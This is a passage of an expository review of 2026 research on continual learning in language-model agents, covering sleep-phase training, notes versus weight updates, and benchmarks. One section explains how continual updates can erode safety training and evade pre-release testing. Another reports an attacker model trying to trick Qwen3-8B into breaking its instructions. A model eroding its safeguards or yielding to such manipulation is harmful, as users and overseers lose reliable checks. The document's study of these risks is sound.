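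Test-time training updates a model's weights while it works on a problem, for example by training it on the solved examples that come with a puzzle. This counts as continual learning only if the system keeps the updated weights afterwards.

### Google's sleep framework

Google's researchers combine several of these ideas in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026). Their model takes in new information during a "wake" phase and trains on text it generates itself during a "sleep" phase, a design inspired by the replay of memories in the sleeping brain. Google Research presented the work in *The sleep framework* in October 2026. The research builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which treats a model as a set of smaller, nested learning problems.

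The model contains a chain of blocks of weights that change at different rates. One block might change ten times as often as the next. Fast blocks adapt quickly, but each update can overwrite what they learned before. The system therefore passes their contents on before each update:

1. It calculates the fast block's next update without applying it.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, of the same thin kind that LoRA uses, to the next slower block.
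3. It sets up a teacher and a student. The teacher is the model as it was. The student has the updated fast block and the new weights in the slower one. Training changes only these new weights, until the student answers much as the teacher does.
4. It applies the update to the fast block and clears out any small sets of weights that earlier sleep phases added there.

The teacher writes the practice text, since the model receives little or no outside data while it sleeps. Part of the training matches the two models' probabilities, as in self-distillation. The researchers found that this gave the student the knowledge but that the student made poor use of it. They therefore also give the student the beginning of a text by the teacher and reward it for continuing in a similar way. One part of the reward depends on whether the meaning is the same. Another depends on the wording, and equals

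1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

unless the number of edits exceeds a limit, in which case it is zero. If five edits would turn the student's 20 tokens into the teacher's, this part is 0.75.

The new lesson doesn't overwrite the slower block's existing weights, which stay fixed during this step, but the model needs more weights as it learns. Developers can build in spare weights and activate them gradually, but the slowest block has no slower one to pass its contents to, so its spare weights could eventually run out.

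### Dreaming, and what it adds

The next step, "dreaming", builds on an earlier system called SEAL. (Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses the same word for organising notes.) The model reads some new material and writes several practice texts about it. While it writes, the system activates randomly chosen sets of weights to bring in unrelated knowledge. The system then selects the texts that would change the model most, along with a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy then does better on the task, the system rewards the model for writing that text. Over time, the model should learn to write texts that are useful to train on.

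Behrouz and colleagues tested this with questions about passages that the model could no longer see when it answered. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement came from dreaming. SEAL already had a version of it, and the complete framework beat SEAL by only two or three points.

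On competition mathematics problems from 2024, sleep raised the score of a model with eight billion weights from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.4% for GRPO. A model trained with sleep also solved 80% of a set of abstract puzzles, against 72.5% for SEAL and 10% for test-time training, but the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had first filtered out those that were unsolvable under standard settings. In another experiment, models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their training, one after the other. The version with the most sleep stages translated both nearly as well as when it learned each one alone, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot at least one.

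This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn a few things in succession without much damage, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that sleeps every night for years. The model in the passage test learned all 200 passages in a single training run, and two languages are a very short sequence. Wang and colleagues' results show how much can go wrong by the fourth stage. Dreaming also requires a way to tell whether a copy has improved, which is easy with a set of questions and answers but much harder for a podcast editor's judgement.

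### Facts learned by rote

In the passage test, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by only 1.5 points, although the answers were in the training text. Fine-tuning had trained the model to predict the passage rather than to answer questions about it. The fine-tuned model in Lampinen and colleagues' celebrity test failed in a similar way.

A weight update can therefore store a statement without teaching the model to use it. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Electronics prices are in cents." The model may learn to complete that sentence perfectly and still report that a pair of headphones listed at 4999 costs $4,999. The sentence would then be like a diary entry in the model's weights, but one that no search could retrieve. Dreaming probably helps because it trains the model on practice texts that restate the material and draw out its consequences, rather than on the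 original wording alone.

Javidnia (2026), in *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, separates the two kinds of change mathematically. In his system, a network learns from new examples while a patch corrects its answers to a finite list of inputs. Outside small regions around those inputs, the patch does nothing. Together they can improve on the current examples exactly as much as unrestricted training would, even if the network itself has learned much less. Under the theorem's conditions, the network's own share of the improvement is at least

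λκ/3

where λ is the fraction of the permitted step that the network takes. The other factor, κ, measures how compatible the new lesson is with the behaviour that the system has to protect. In the two-weight model, training on task B pushes the weights in the direction (1, 0). Removing the part of this that would change the answer to task A leaves (½, −½). The squared length falls from 1 to ½, so κ is ½. With λ = 1, the theorem guarantees that the network itself makes at least a sixth of the improvement. The real share may be much larger, but a perfect score on the training examples wouldn't reveal it.

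Javidnia also ran experiments that varied κ while holding constant how much a network could learn without protection. Image and text networks retained more of the lesson when it was more compatible with what they already did. So some experience may be harder to write into the weights safely, whichever method engineers use.

A lesson can also spread too far. *Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) tests this with false facts, which a model can't have learned already. After learning that Angola is in Antarctica, the model should still place Kenya in Africa. The paper's system stores information as vectors in a separate memory, guided by written instructions, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. A clinic could use a phone call to teach it when nurses refer patients to a doctor, while telling it to ignore any drug doses they mention. Bennett and colleagues report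 that the system ignored unwanted material better than systems that put the text in the context. Weight updates need similar precision. The lesson about cents should change how a model reads the price of headphones, including in questions it has never seen, without making it divide the price of a guitar by 100.

### Oversight of a model that keeps changing

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests whether it refuses dangerous requests and what harm it could help people do. The results apply to the weights at that moment, and later updates can change the model's behaviour, even if they were meant only to teach it about a customer's database. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE, on which models trained on a series of new tasks lost some of their safety training and general abilities.

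A developer could watch for this by adding safety tests to the forgetting matrix. One column might be the percentage of dangerous requests that the model refuses, and the system would reject any update that lowered it too far. But the tests have to be rerun after every update. If 10,000 customers each have an adapter that trains every night, that is 3.65 million rounds of testing a year. Checking only a sample of adapters would require less testing but could miss one that would have failed.

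Even a full set of tests covers only the situations someone thought of, and a reviewer can't check the others by reading the weights.

Updates are also hard to undo. A developer can save a copy of the model before each update and restore it later, but that discards everything the model has learned since. In the sleep framework, each sleep phase puts its lesson into a separate set of new weights, so engineers could perhaps switch off a recent lesson. But a later sleep phase may move the contents of that set to a slower block, mixed with other lessons, and clear the original. If a customer then asked the company to delete what the model had learned from their files, the company might have to restore an old copy and repeat all the later training without those files.

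People outside the company would have even less information. *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* (Forrester, 2026) points out that a model with regular sleep phases would no longer have a fixed knowledge cutoff, only an update schedule that outsiders can't see. A researcher who found a dangerous behaviour on Monday might be unable to reproduce it on Friday, and wouldn't know whether the company had fixed it or the model had changed for another reason. Giving every update a version number would at least show that the model had changed, and keeping old versions available would let the researcher repeat the test.

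## Notes and weight updates compared on the same tasks

A model whose weights keep changing is harder to test, and the changes are harder to undo. Those drawbacks might be acceptable if weight updates taught an agent more than notes do, but until recently it was hard to tell whether they did. Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that people who build note systems and people who train models have mostly worked separately, and their different tasks and scoring make the reported gains hard to compare. Several studies from 2026 tested both approaches on the same tasks, with conflicting results about which is better.

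### Scoring each task before learning from it

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: 22 repairs to the Python library xarray, 21 chores in simulated apps, 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to fix on one financial database. Tasks in the same environment have a lot in common, so experience with early ones should help with later ones.

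The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. Then it learned from the results, made at least one more round of unscored attempts, learned from those, and moved on. If p_j is the share of the scored attempts at task j that succeeded, the score over N tasks is

S = (1/N) Σ p_j

An agent can raise S only by carrying something over from earlier tasks, because it has not yet learned anything from the task in hand. The researchers ran every method on five different orders of the tasks. These are the success rates in percent:

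| What the agent learned with | Code repairs | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Transcripts in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Transcripts and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
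| Transcripts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

The transcripts here come only from successful attempts, one per task, up to a total of about 76,000 tokens. This selection rule was the best of four.

Transcripts added about 21 points and reinforcement learning about 8. Using both added only 2 points more than transcripts alone, a small gain given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. Reinforcement learning helped most under a rule that also kept failed attempts, where it raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved the score in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. It may partly teach the agent to cope with poor notes, which would matter less when the notes are good.

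Some of the benefit of transcripts may be close to lookup. The 21 app tasks are three variants each of seven templates, so the context often held a near-copy of the new task. Lookup explains the code repair results less well, because success there rose from 13.4% to 35.6% under a rule that fitted only about three of the long repair transcripts into the context.

### Fewer lookups, and fewer checks

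When the agent had transcripts in its context, it searched less code, looked around the laboratory less, and almost stopped consulting the apps' documentation. Its attempts were shorter and it ran out of turns less often. But on the database it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running anything first, and it made more wrong submissions as well as more right ones.

Adding reinforcement learning kept the lookups low and brought back some of the checks. In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways and request payment from three roommates. In one attempt with transcripts alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished immediately. In an attempt with both transcripts and reinforcement learning, it worked out the correct $29.75, read the requests back, and finished. All 16 attempts with both passed, compared with 10 of 16 with transcripts alone. However,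 the agent read the requests back in fewer than half of the attempts with both, so checking can't be the whole explanation. Mirtaheri and colleagues accept that they have not shown the checks caused the gains, and suggest experiments that force or forbid checking.

Self-distillation (SDPO) restored the checks less consistently than reinforcement learning (GRPO). One hypothesis is that the teacher needs to explore less because it is given a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one, and the student learns to skip exploration too. The comparison was also uneven, because GRPO took eight training steps per task and SDPO took three, though SDPO had more attempts to learn from.

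### Removing the notes or the adapter

Mirtaheri and colleagues also took agents that had learned with both transcripts and GRPO, removed either the transcripts or the GRPO-trained adapter, and retested the agents on tasks they had already seen. On the code repairs, one agent solved 43.8% with both, 32.1% with only its adapter, and 23.6% with only its transcripts. In three of the four environments, the adapter alone beat an untrained model, so training had improved performance even without transcripts. On the app tasks, the adapter alone did worse than an untrained model, which suggests that the agent had come to rely on its transcripts.

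Transcripts from any of the other environments also improved code repair, even though a record of database work contains no facts about xarray. Perhaps the agent learned from them what a finished attempt looks like. On the app tasks, however, transcripts from other environments lowered success. These results come from one trained agent per rule and environment.

Cheng-Yin Tu's *Externalise the Memory* isolates the effect of notes more cleanly. In this preregistered study, Gemma-4-31B moved a simulated robot arm and had to bring its hand within five centimetres of a cube. After each attempt it wrote a lesson, and before later attempts the system retrieved lessons from similar situations, each with its first camera image. Tu then trained four adapters on the same 2,791 steps from these attempts, varying only what the training text contained besides the actions. The table gives successes out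 of 100:

| Training text for the adapter | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 22 | 48 |
| Actions | 25 | 53 |
| Actions and reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Actions and lessons | 19 | 55 |
| Actions, reasoning and lessons | 26 | 53 |

(The 22 comes from a separate run with different starting positions.)

The main test of training lessons into the weights compared the 26 with the 25. It was too small to settle much, because only a difference of at least about 14 points would have been significant. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that training had stored the lessons, but did not conclude that training can't store them. The effect of notes is much clearer, and once the agent had them, no adapter made a detectable difference.

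An exploratory analysis suggests why. Without memory, the model's first move tended to go too far to one side. Each of the four adapters reduced this error by a similar amount wherever the cube was, whereas with notes the correction varied with the cube's position. Training had taught the model the average correction but not how to adjust it for position. A larger adapter or more data might have done better. The notes also had the advantage of including images, while the training text contained only the gist of each lesson. On a harder task with two arms, notes raised success only from 14 to 20 out of 100, which could be chance.

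### Old facts and missing facts

The robot had to learn how to act. Fang and colleagues tested memory for facts about eight users, where weights did much better at first. These are percentages of correct answers with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Source of the answer | Fresh questions | 80 sessions later | Fresh questions about facts never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved notes | 47.8 | 40.1 | 89.1 |
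| All notes that fit in context | 51.9 | – | 70.5 |
| Adapter, ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9 | – | 88.8 |
| Adapter, self-distillation | 59.9 | 32.4 | 81.7 |
| Self-distilled adapter, checked against notes | 66.1 | 48.4 | 99.4 |

On new questions, the self-distilled adapter beat retrieval for every user. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave much worse results, so researchers who tested only ordinary fine-tuning would have concluded that weights are a poor place to store facts.

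The self-distilled adapter declined most questions about facts that no session had recorded, because its training included practice questions of this kind. In a related test without those practice questions, correct answers in this category fell from 88% to 1%. The adapter seems to have learned which types of question to decline, rather than how to detect that it lacks a fact. As its recall of older facts worsened, it rarely declined questions about them, and its invented answers rose from 33% to 55% over eighty sessions.

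In the combined system, the adapter answers first and a second step checks the answer against retrieved notes. If the notes don't support it, the original model answers again from the notes. The combined system did better than either method alone at every question age, but worse than the adapter alone on questions involving conflicting information.

### Different kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, while varying what changes from one stage to the next. Two rewrite text that the model always sees. GEPA tries changes to a prompt and keeps the best, while ACE edits a "playbook" of tips. Another four train all the weights, by ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation (SDFT), GRPO or SDPO. Of the last two, Cartridges compresses text into a small add-on, and In-place TTT compresses it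 into temporary weight changes.

| What changed | Test | Strongest results |
|---|---|---|
| The domain | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GEPA learned the most changes; GRPO learned some with less damage |
| A slow trend | Whether a share rises or falls after the company's annual report, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT and Cartridges did best on later years |
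| The agent's surroundings | Chains of linked actions in Gmail | Both methods tested improved on no learning |

In the domain test, GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. Part of the loss may have come from answer formatting, since each subject required a different format and answers in the wrong format scored zero. A harness could also keep a separate prompt for each subject, which this test did not allow.

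GEPA's score on changed facts reached 0.24 out of 1, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. But many of the changes were poor material for learning. One item asked for São Paulo's twin city and accepted only Buenos Aires, though a city can have many twins. When the researchers filtered out such items and gave credit for partly correct answers, most of the damage disappeared, but so did much of the apparent learning. GRPO and SDPO scored only about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 for an untrained model.

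On the share-price task, SDFT reached about 62% on later years, but with a margin of error of about 13 points, because only one later year was left to test by then and each year had only 50 test reports. GRPO got worse on this task, probably because a share price is a very noisy measure of how well the model read a report.

The Gmail test doesn't show whether notes or weight updates work better, because the two methods were tested on different models and learned from different data. ACE, which uses notes, raised a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains, using the model's own experience. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0%, but used successful attempts by larger models. At ten steps, almost every chain failed with either method.

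Harrington and colleagues conclude that methods that change only the prompt are insufficient for most kinds of change. Their evidence concerns a single prompt or playbook that the system keeps rewriting. None of their agents retrieved individual notes or kept full transcripts of earlier tasks, which worked best for Mirtaheri and colleagues.

The two papers also use the name SDPO differently. Mirtaheri's group trains a student model to match a teacher that has seen feedback. Harrington and colleagues cite the same source for the method but describe training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their SDPO scores therefore can't be treated as results for the same method.

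### A clear win for weight updates

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, gave Qwen3-8B instructions containing several rules, and had another model try to trick it into breaking one. The attacker had up to three tries in each of 100 scenarios and changed its approach after each failure. A program checked every reply. These are the percentages of attacks that the model resisted:

| Method | Scenarios not yet seen | All scenarios at the end |
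|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 |
| Feedback records in context | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2 | 75.2 |

(PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement-learning methods that, unlike GRPO, need only one attempt at each task.)

The final test reused scenarios from training, so the column for unseen scenarios is better evidence of general learning. We would expect this pattern from Xu and colleagues' theorem about stored cases, because each scenario combined rules in a new way.

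But the context method was weak. It had at most 20,000 tokens of records, which contained the attacker's messages, the verdicts and the feedback, but not the model's replies. The feedback was mostly that the message was an attack and that the model's instructions took priority, which adds little to the instructions themselves. Examples of successful replies, or a list of the attacker's usual tricks, might have helped more.

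The SDPO used here is the same kind of self-distillation that Mirtaheri and colleagues used, but in their study it scored worse than no learning at all. The tasks may account for the difference. Here, "Follow your instructions whatever the user says" is good advice in every scenario, and the model has nothing to look up before replying. In their database tasks, the solution to one problem is much less useful for the next, and a student model that copies a well-informed teacher may stop inspecting the data.

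### Why the results differ

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) argue in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* that such studies disagree because a record of experience mixes items that belong in different places. They divided the experience of phone-operating agents into four kinds of item, then put the same items either in the context or in an adapter, using three families of models with seven or eight billion weights.

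Two measurements made before any training predicted whether notes or weight updates would work better. Recurrence, r, is the share of unrelated tasks in the same app in which an item comes up again. Situation dependence, κ, is how much less reliable the item is when the current screen only roughly matches the one where the agent learned it.

| Kind of item | r | κ | Advantage of weights, in points |
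|---|---|---|---|
| Where a button or field is | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Which action worked after another failed | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
| What must be true before an action works | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| A sequence of steps | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

Their fitted rule sends an item to the weights when

11.29r − 5.73κ − 1.28

is positive. This gives about 2.5 for the position of a button and −4.5 for a sequence of steps. When they fitted the rule on two model families and tested it on the third, it was right in all 24 cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each kind of item had similar values of r and κ in every family. A better test was to split two of the kinds into items that recur often and items that don't. The rule then predicted opposite destinations for the two halves, and was right each time.

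With all items pooled, one model gained 7.1 points from weight updates and 8.0 from context, which looks like a tie. Using the rule to assign each kind of item to weights or context scored 3.5 points higher on average than putting everything in whichever of the two worked better.

This fits two of the conflicting results well. Resisting manipulation is useful in every attack scenario, so it suits the weights. The robot's correction depends on where the cube is, so it suits notes. But a user's salary rarely comes up in unrelated conversations, yet Fang and colleagues' adapters did well on such fresh facts. Their training included questions about each fact in several wordings, and repetition itself seems to matter. When Wu and colleagues copied each sequence of steps eight times before training, the advantage of context shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8.

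The number of tasks also matters, because a note can help on the next task, while training usually needs many examples. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning alone matched transcripts only on the database, which had twice as many tasks as any other environment. The environments also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

The studies also gave both sides very different material to work with:

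| Study | Material in context | Feedback for weight updates | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Full transcripts | A reliable grader and 16 attempts at a time | Context, and both together slightly more |
| Harrington and colleagues | One prompt or playbook | Correct answers or verdicts, some of them noisy | Depends on what changed |
| *Externalise the Memory* | Retrieved lessons with images | Good and bad steps from earlier attempts | Context |
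| Fang and colleagues | Five notes, or as many as fit | A teacher that could see the facts | Weights at first, retrieval later |
| Fallah and colleagues | Short feedback records | A program that checked the rules | Weights |

Few users would let an agent try the same job 16 times, or could grade each attempt reliably. Real work also changes. Wu and colleagues trained agents on one version of some apps and tested them on the next. Adapters trained on the old version lowered success by 8.4 points, while up-to-date notes alone raised it by 3.3. Agents with both did worse than agents with only the notes, so the notes did not fully offset the effect of the outdated training.

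### What small models can show

None of these experiments trained a frontier model. The largest model whose weights changed in the five comparisons had about 31 billion parameters, and most had eight or nine billion. Mirtaheri et al. and Harrington et al. also ran their Qwen models without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model with time to reason might detect that it hadn't tested a query or that an old transcript didn't apply.

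Fang and colleagues repeated their test of fresh facts at three sizes:

| Source of the answer | 4 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, self-distillation | 57.4 | 59.9 | 62.6 |
| All notes that fit in context | 48.0 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Five retrieved notes | 45.6 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Adapter, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.9 | 36.9 | 58.3 |

As model size increases, the adapter's lead over a model reading all the notes that fit shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.2, but its lead over retrieval grows from 11.8 points to 15.2. Ordinary fine-tuning improves more than any other method. Larger models apparently make better use of both long contexts and training. We can't tell from three sizes of one model family which would improve faster in still larger models, or whether long contexts would win at frontier scale.

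Frontier models may also gain less from some kinds of training. When Wu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model on sequences of steps from its own experience, it gained 0.9 points, 0.6 of which came from practising tasks it could already do. A model that has already had extensive practice might gain less. Notes also transferred better to a larger model. Notes from the eight-billion-weight model raised the success of a related 32-billion-weight model by 3.2 points, while training the larger model on the same material lowered it by 1.4 points.

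Experiments on small models show that a weight update can add to what good notes provide, that notes can lead an agent to skip checks, and that a poorly chosen training method can leave an agent worse off than no learning. These experiments don't establish how often any of this happens in frontier systems, or which approach would work better there. Answering those questions would take the compute-matched test that Xu and colleagues found missing. Few people outside the companies that own frontier models could run it, because it requires access to the weights.

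## Tests that tell learning from lookup

Even with access to the weights, researchers could not settle the comparison without tasks on which a system can improve only by learning. Many memory tests don't provide such tasks. LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, tests systems with questions about long conversations. If a user says in March that she has moved to Leeds, a later question might be where she lives. A system that saves every message and searches well will get this right, even if nothing it saves makes it better at a job. Xu and colleagues complain that such tests reward better storage and retrieval.

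A low score proves little either. H.M. could not have answered questions about his practice sessions, yet his mirror tracing improved.

*SCLATE* (2026) makes two similar tests stricter. It divides each conversation into sessions on consecutive simulated days and stops the agent's program between them, so the agent can't answer from text that is still in its context. This tests whether the agent retains a fact between sessions, but not whether it can do anything new with that fact.

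### Six jobs with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026 to measure improvement directly. The database with prices in cents is one of its six domains:

| Domain | Length | What the agent can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including ones that fall silent for long periods | More channels become active |
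| Software repair | 19 bugs | How two Python projects organise their code and tests | The second project replaces the first |
| Epidemiology | 20 sets of patient data | Which traits predict survival from a fictional disease | Each of five studies records different traits and has a biased sample |
| Database | 40 questions | What the columns mean | Tables and prices change after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times, and two earlier ones return |
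| Sales forecasts | 12 yearly forecasts | How demand grows for groups of products | The agent sees a different store each year |

A task qualifies only if an inexperienced system scores well below the maximum, the problems share a hidden structure that can be discovered, and early problems give clues to later ones. Two or three experts reviewed each task. The hidden structure should also be absent from the model's training data. The software task may not meet this condition, because both projects are public and a model may already know their code.

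The researchers run each system with its experience carried forward, and also as a stateless baseline. The difference between the two scores is the gain. Since the domains use different scales, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Normalised gain is the share of the gap between a system's score without experience and the maximum score that the system closes with experience. If the maximum is 1, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60 = 25%. A system that rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 25%. One that scores 0.80 both times gets zero, although its final score is higher than that of the system that improved to 0.55.

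In some domains, no learner could reach 100%. In the database domain, that would mean answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, even the first question about a database the agent has never seen. Human scores would help show what a good learner can achieve, but according to Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard, work on them is still under way.

### Transcripts against memory systems

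Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and method, all with frozen weights. These are the results for the two models they paired with several methods. "Score" uses the same formula as normalised gain but always compares the system with a stateless GPT-5.4, so it measures overall performance.

| Model | Method | Normalised gain | Score | Cost per full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full transcripts | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
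| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad the model rewrites | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full transcripts | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad the model rewrites | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |

Plain transcripts had the highest gain of any system, 25.4%, and clearly beat the notepads and ACE, but they did not beat Mem0 on gain when both used GPT-5.4. On the public leaderboard in late November 2026, which gives slightly different figures for the same 12 systems, Mem0 led by 22.4% to 18.9%. So transcripts beat most of the dedicated memory systems in this test, but not all.

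The margins of error also understate the uncertainty in the gains. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but each stateless baseline only once, and the margins leave out any luck in the baseline. In poker, GPT-5.4's baseline won about 134 big blinds (the unit of betting) in the transcript comparison, 81 in the notepad comparison, 142 in the ACE comparison and 90 in the Mem0 comparison. Differences in the software around the model may explain some of this spread, but none of these baselines carried anything from one hand to the next.

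A high gain can also come from a very low baseline. In epidemiology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems but the lowest final score, so readers need both numbers. In poker, the same notepad cut the model's winnings from about 317 big blinds to 115.

One agent let its latest result outweigh years of data. It forecast flat sales for a king-size bed because it thought its previous forecast had been too high. A year later, it decided that forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same bed. In epidemiology, another agent failed to use experience it already had. It needed earlier studies to estimate survival for 28 groups of patients whose traits the current study had not recorded. It had seen the traits in those studies, but decided that the groups "don't apply here" and gave all 28 the same estimates.

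The leaderboard's newest models are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no scores for the leading models of late 2026. Other results suggest that newer models would do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which Asawa and colleagues say measures how well a system acquires skills within one environment. monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's finding that the same persistent memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. But skill within one environment may not carry over to the next, and the threefold difference doesn't show how large either improvement was.

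### An exam without a baseline

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests newer models on longer professional work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes the team has missed, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers.

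An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. In a separate run that gave feedback after a failure and allowed one revision, it passed 47.7% and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. Across 17 systems, the median improvement with feedback and a revision was 5.3 percentage points.

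The improvement combines the effects of feedback and a second chance, and a small amount of luck could produce it. Suppose an agent learns nothing and passes 60% of the levels it attempts. With one submission, it should pass this share of all levels:

(0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴ + 0.6⁵)/5 ≈ 28%

If a revision succeeds by chance one time in eight, the pass rate at each attempted level rises to 65%, and the total rises to about 33%. That increase is nearly as large as the median improvement, even though no lesson carries over between levels.

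The exam has no stateless baseline, in which the agent's saved state would be reset before each task and everything else kept the same. Its developers acknowledge that measuring the contribution of retained knowledge would require this comparison. The results therefore measure how well agents do on long, connected work, but not how much of that performance comes from learning.

The design would allow a better test, because researchers can start an evaluation at any level by supplying the necessary files from earlier levels. They could compare an agent that has worked through the first three levels with a fresh copy that starts at the fourth with the same files. If the experienced agent did better, it would have learned something that the files didn't contain.

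### The order of the tasks

A test can also miss learning because its tasks have too little in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) therefore build sequences in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write code to read dates in one task and code to remove duplicate records in another, then need both for a third. They compare these sequences with ordinary ones, in which earlier work may not be useful.

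The difference between good and bad memory designs was clearer on the controlled sequences than on ordinary ones, where it barely showed. On ordinary sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse. When a study finds no gain on unrelated tasks, the tasks may therefore explain the result more than the agent does. A large gain on a controlled sequence shows that the agent can reuse earlier work when some of it is reusable, but real jobs may offer fewer chances to do so.

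Order matters for another reason in *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains of 100 linked tasks that get progressively harder. Working through the tasks in sequence generally improves performance, but the amount varies widely by model and domain. When tasks get harder, even an agent that learns quickly may score lower over time, so its progress can only be measured against a baseline on the same tasks.

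### Gain and new combinations

Cognitive persistence is a lasting change in what a system can do, caused by its experience, that carries over to new tasks. No single score measures all of this. The tests also need to use the same agent throughout. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out that success in separate evaluations doesn't show that one agent has all the abilities together.

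A gain over a stateless baseline cannot be explained by the model's existing skill or by easy tasks. A second control should give the agent notes of the same length from unrelated work, since even unrelated notes improved code repair in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests code-repair agents on 27 sequences in random order. Agents that kept separate notes for each type of task scored 0.063 higher than agents that used all their notes for every task, but only 0.055 higher than agents that never updated their notes. Using all the notes for every task therefore made agents slightly worse on average than never updating them, which a comparison of the two note systems alone would not have shown.

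A gain could still come from repeating stored answers. To rule this out, Xu and colleagues propose a test they call compositional generalization over time. An agent meets each idea separately over many sessions, then has to combine ideas in ways it has never seen. In the database task, the agent might learn from one question that electronics prices are in cents, and from another that a column named "vrf" marks verified purchases. The test question could then be to find the average price of electronics with at least one verified purchase. The agent needs both lessons to answer it and has no saved answer that fits.

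Researchers should repeat this test as experience accumulates. A capable model may combine ideas well from the start, so a score of 80% after a hundred sessions is little evidence of learning if the model also scored 80% after ten. Xu and colleagues want to compare four versions of the same model: one that retrieves records of experience, one that retrieves rules, one that updates its weights, and one that uses both notes and weight updates. If a frozen version, given the same experience and resources, consistently matched the versions with weight updates on new combinations, they would accept that their performance prediction was wrong for that kind of work.

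*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) already does part of this with agents that act in physical surroundings. An agent completes two basic tasks and then attempts a harder one that builds on them, and the benchmark compares its success rate with that of an agent that starts with the harder task. But an agent can use two relevant lessons learned just before the test much more easily than two among thousands. The design also doesn't show whether an agent gets better at combining lessons as it gains experience.

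### Withholding the notes

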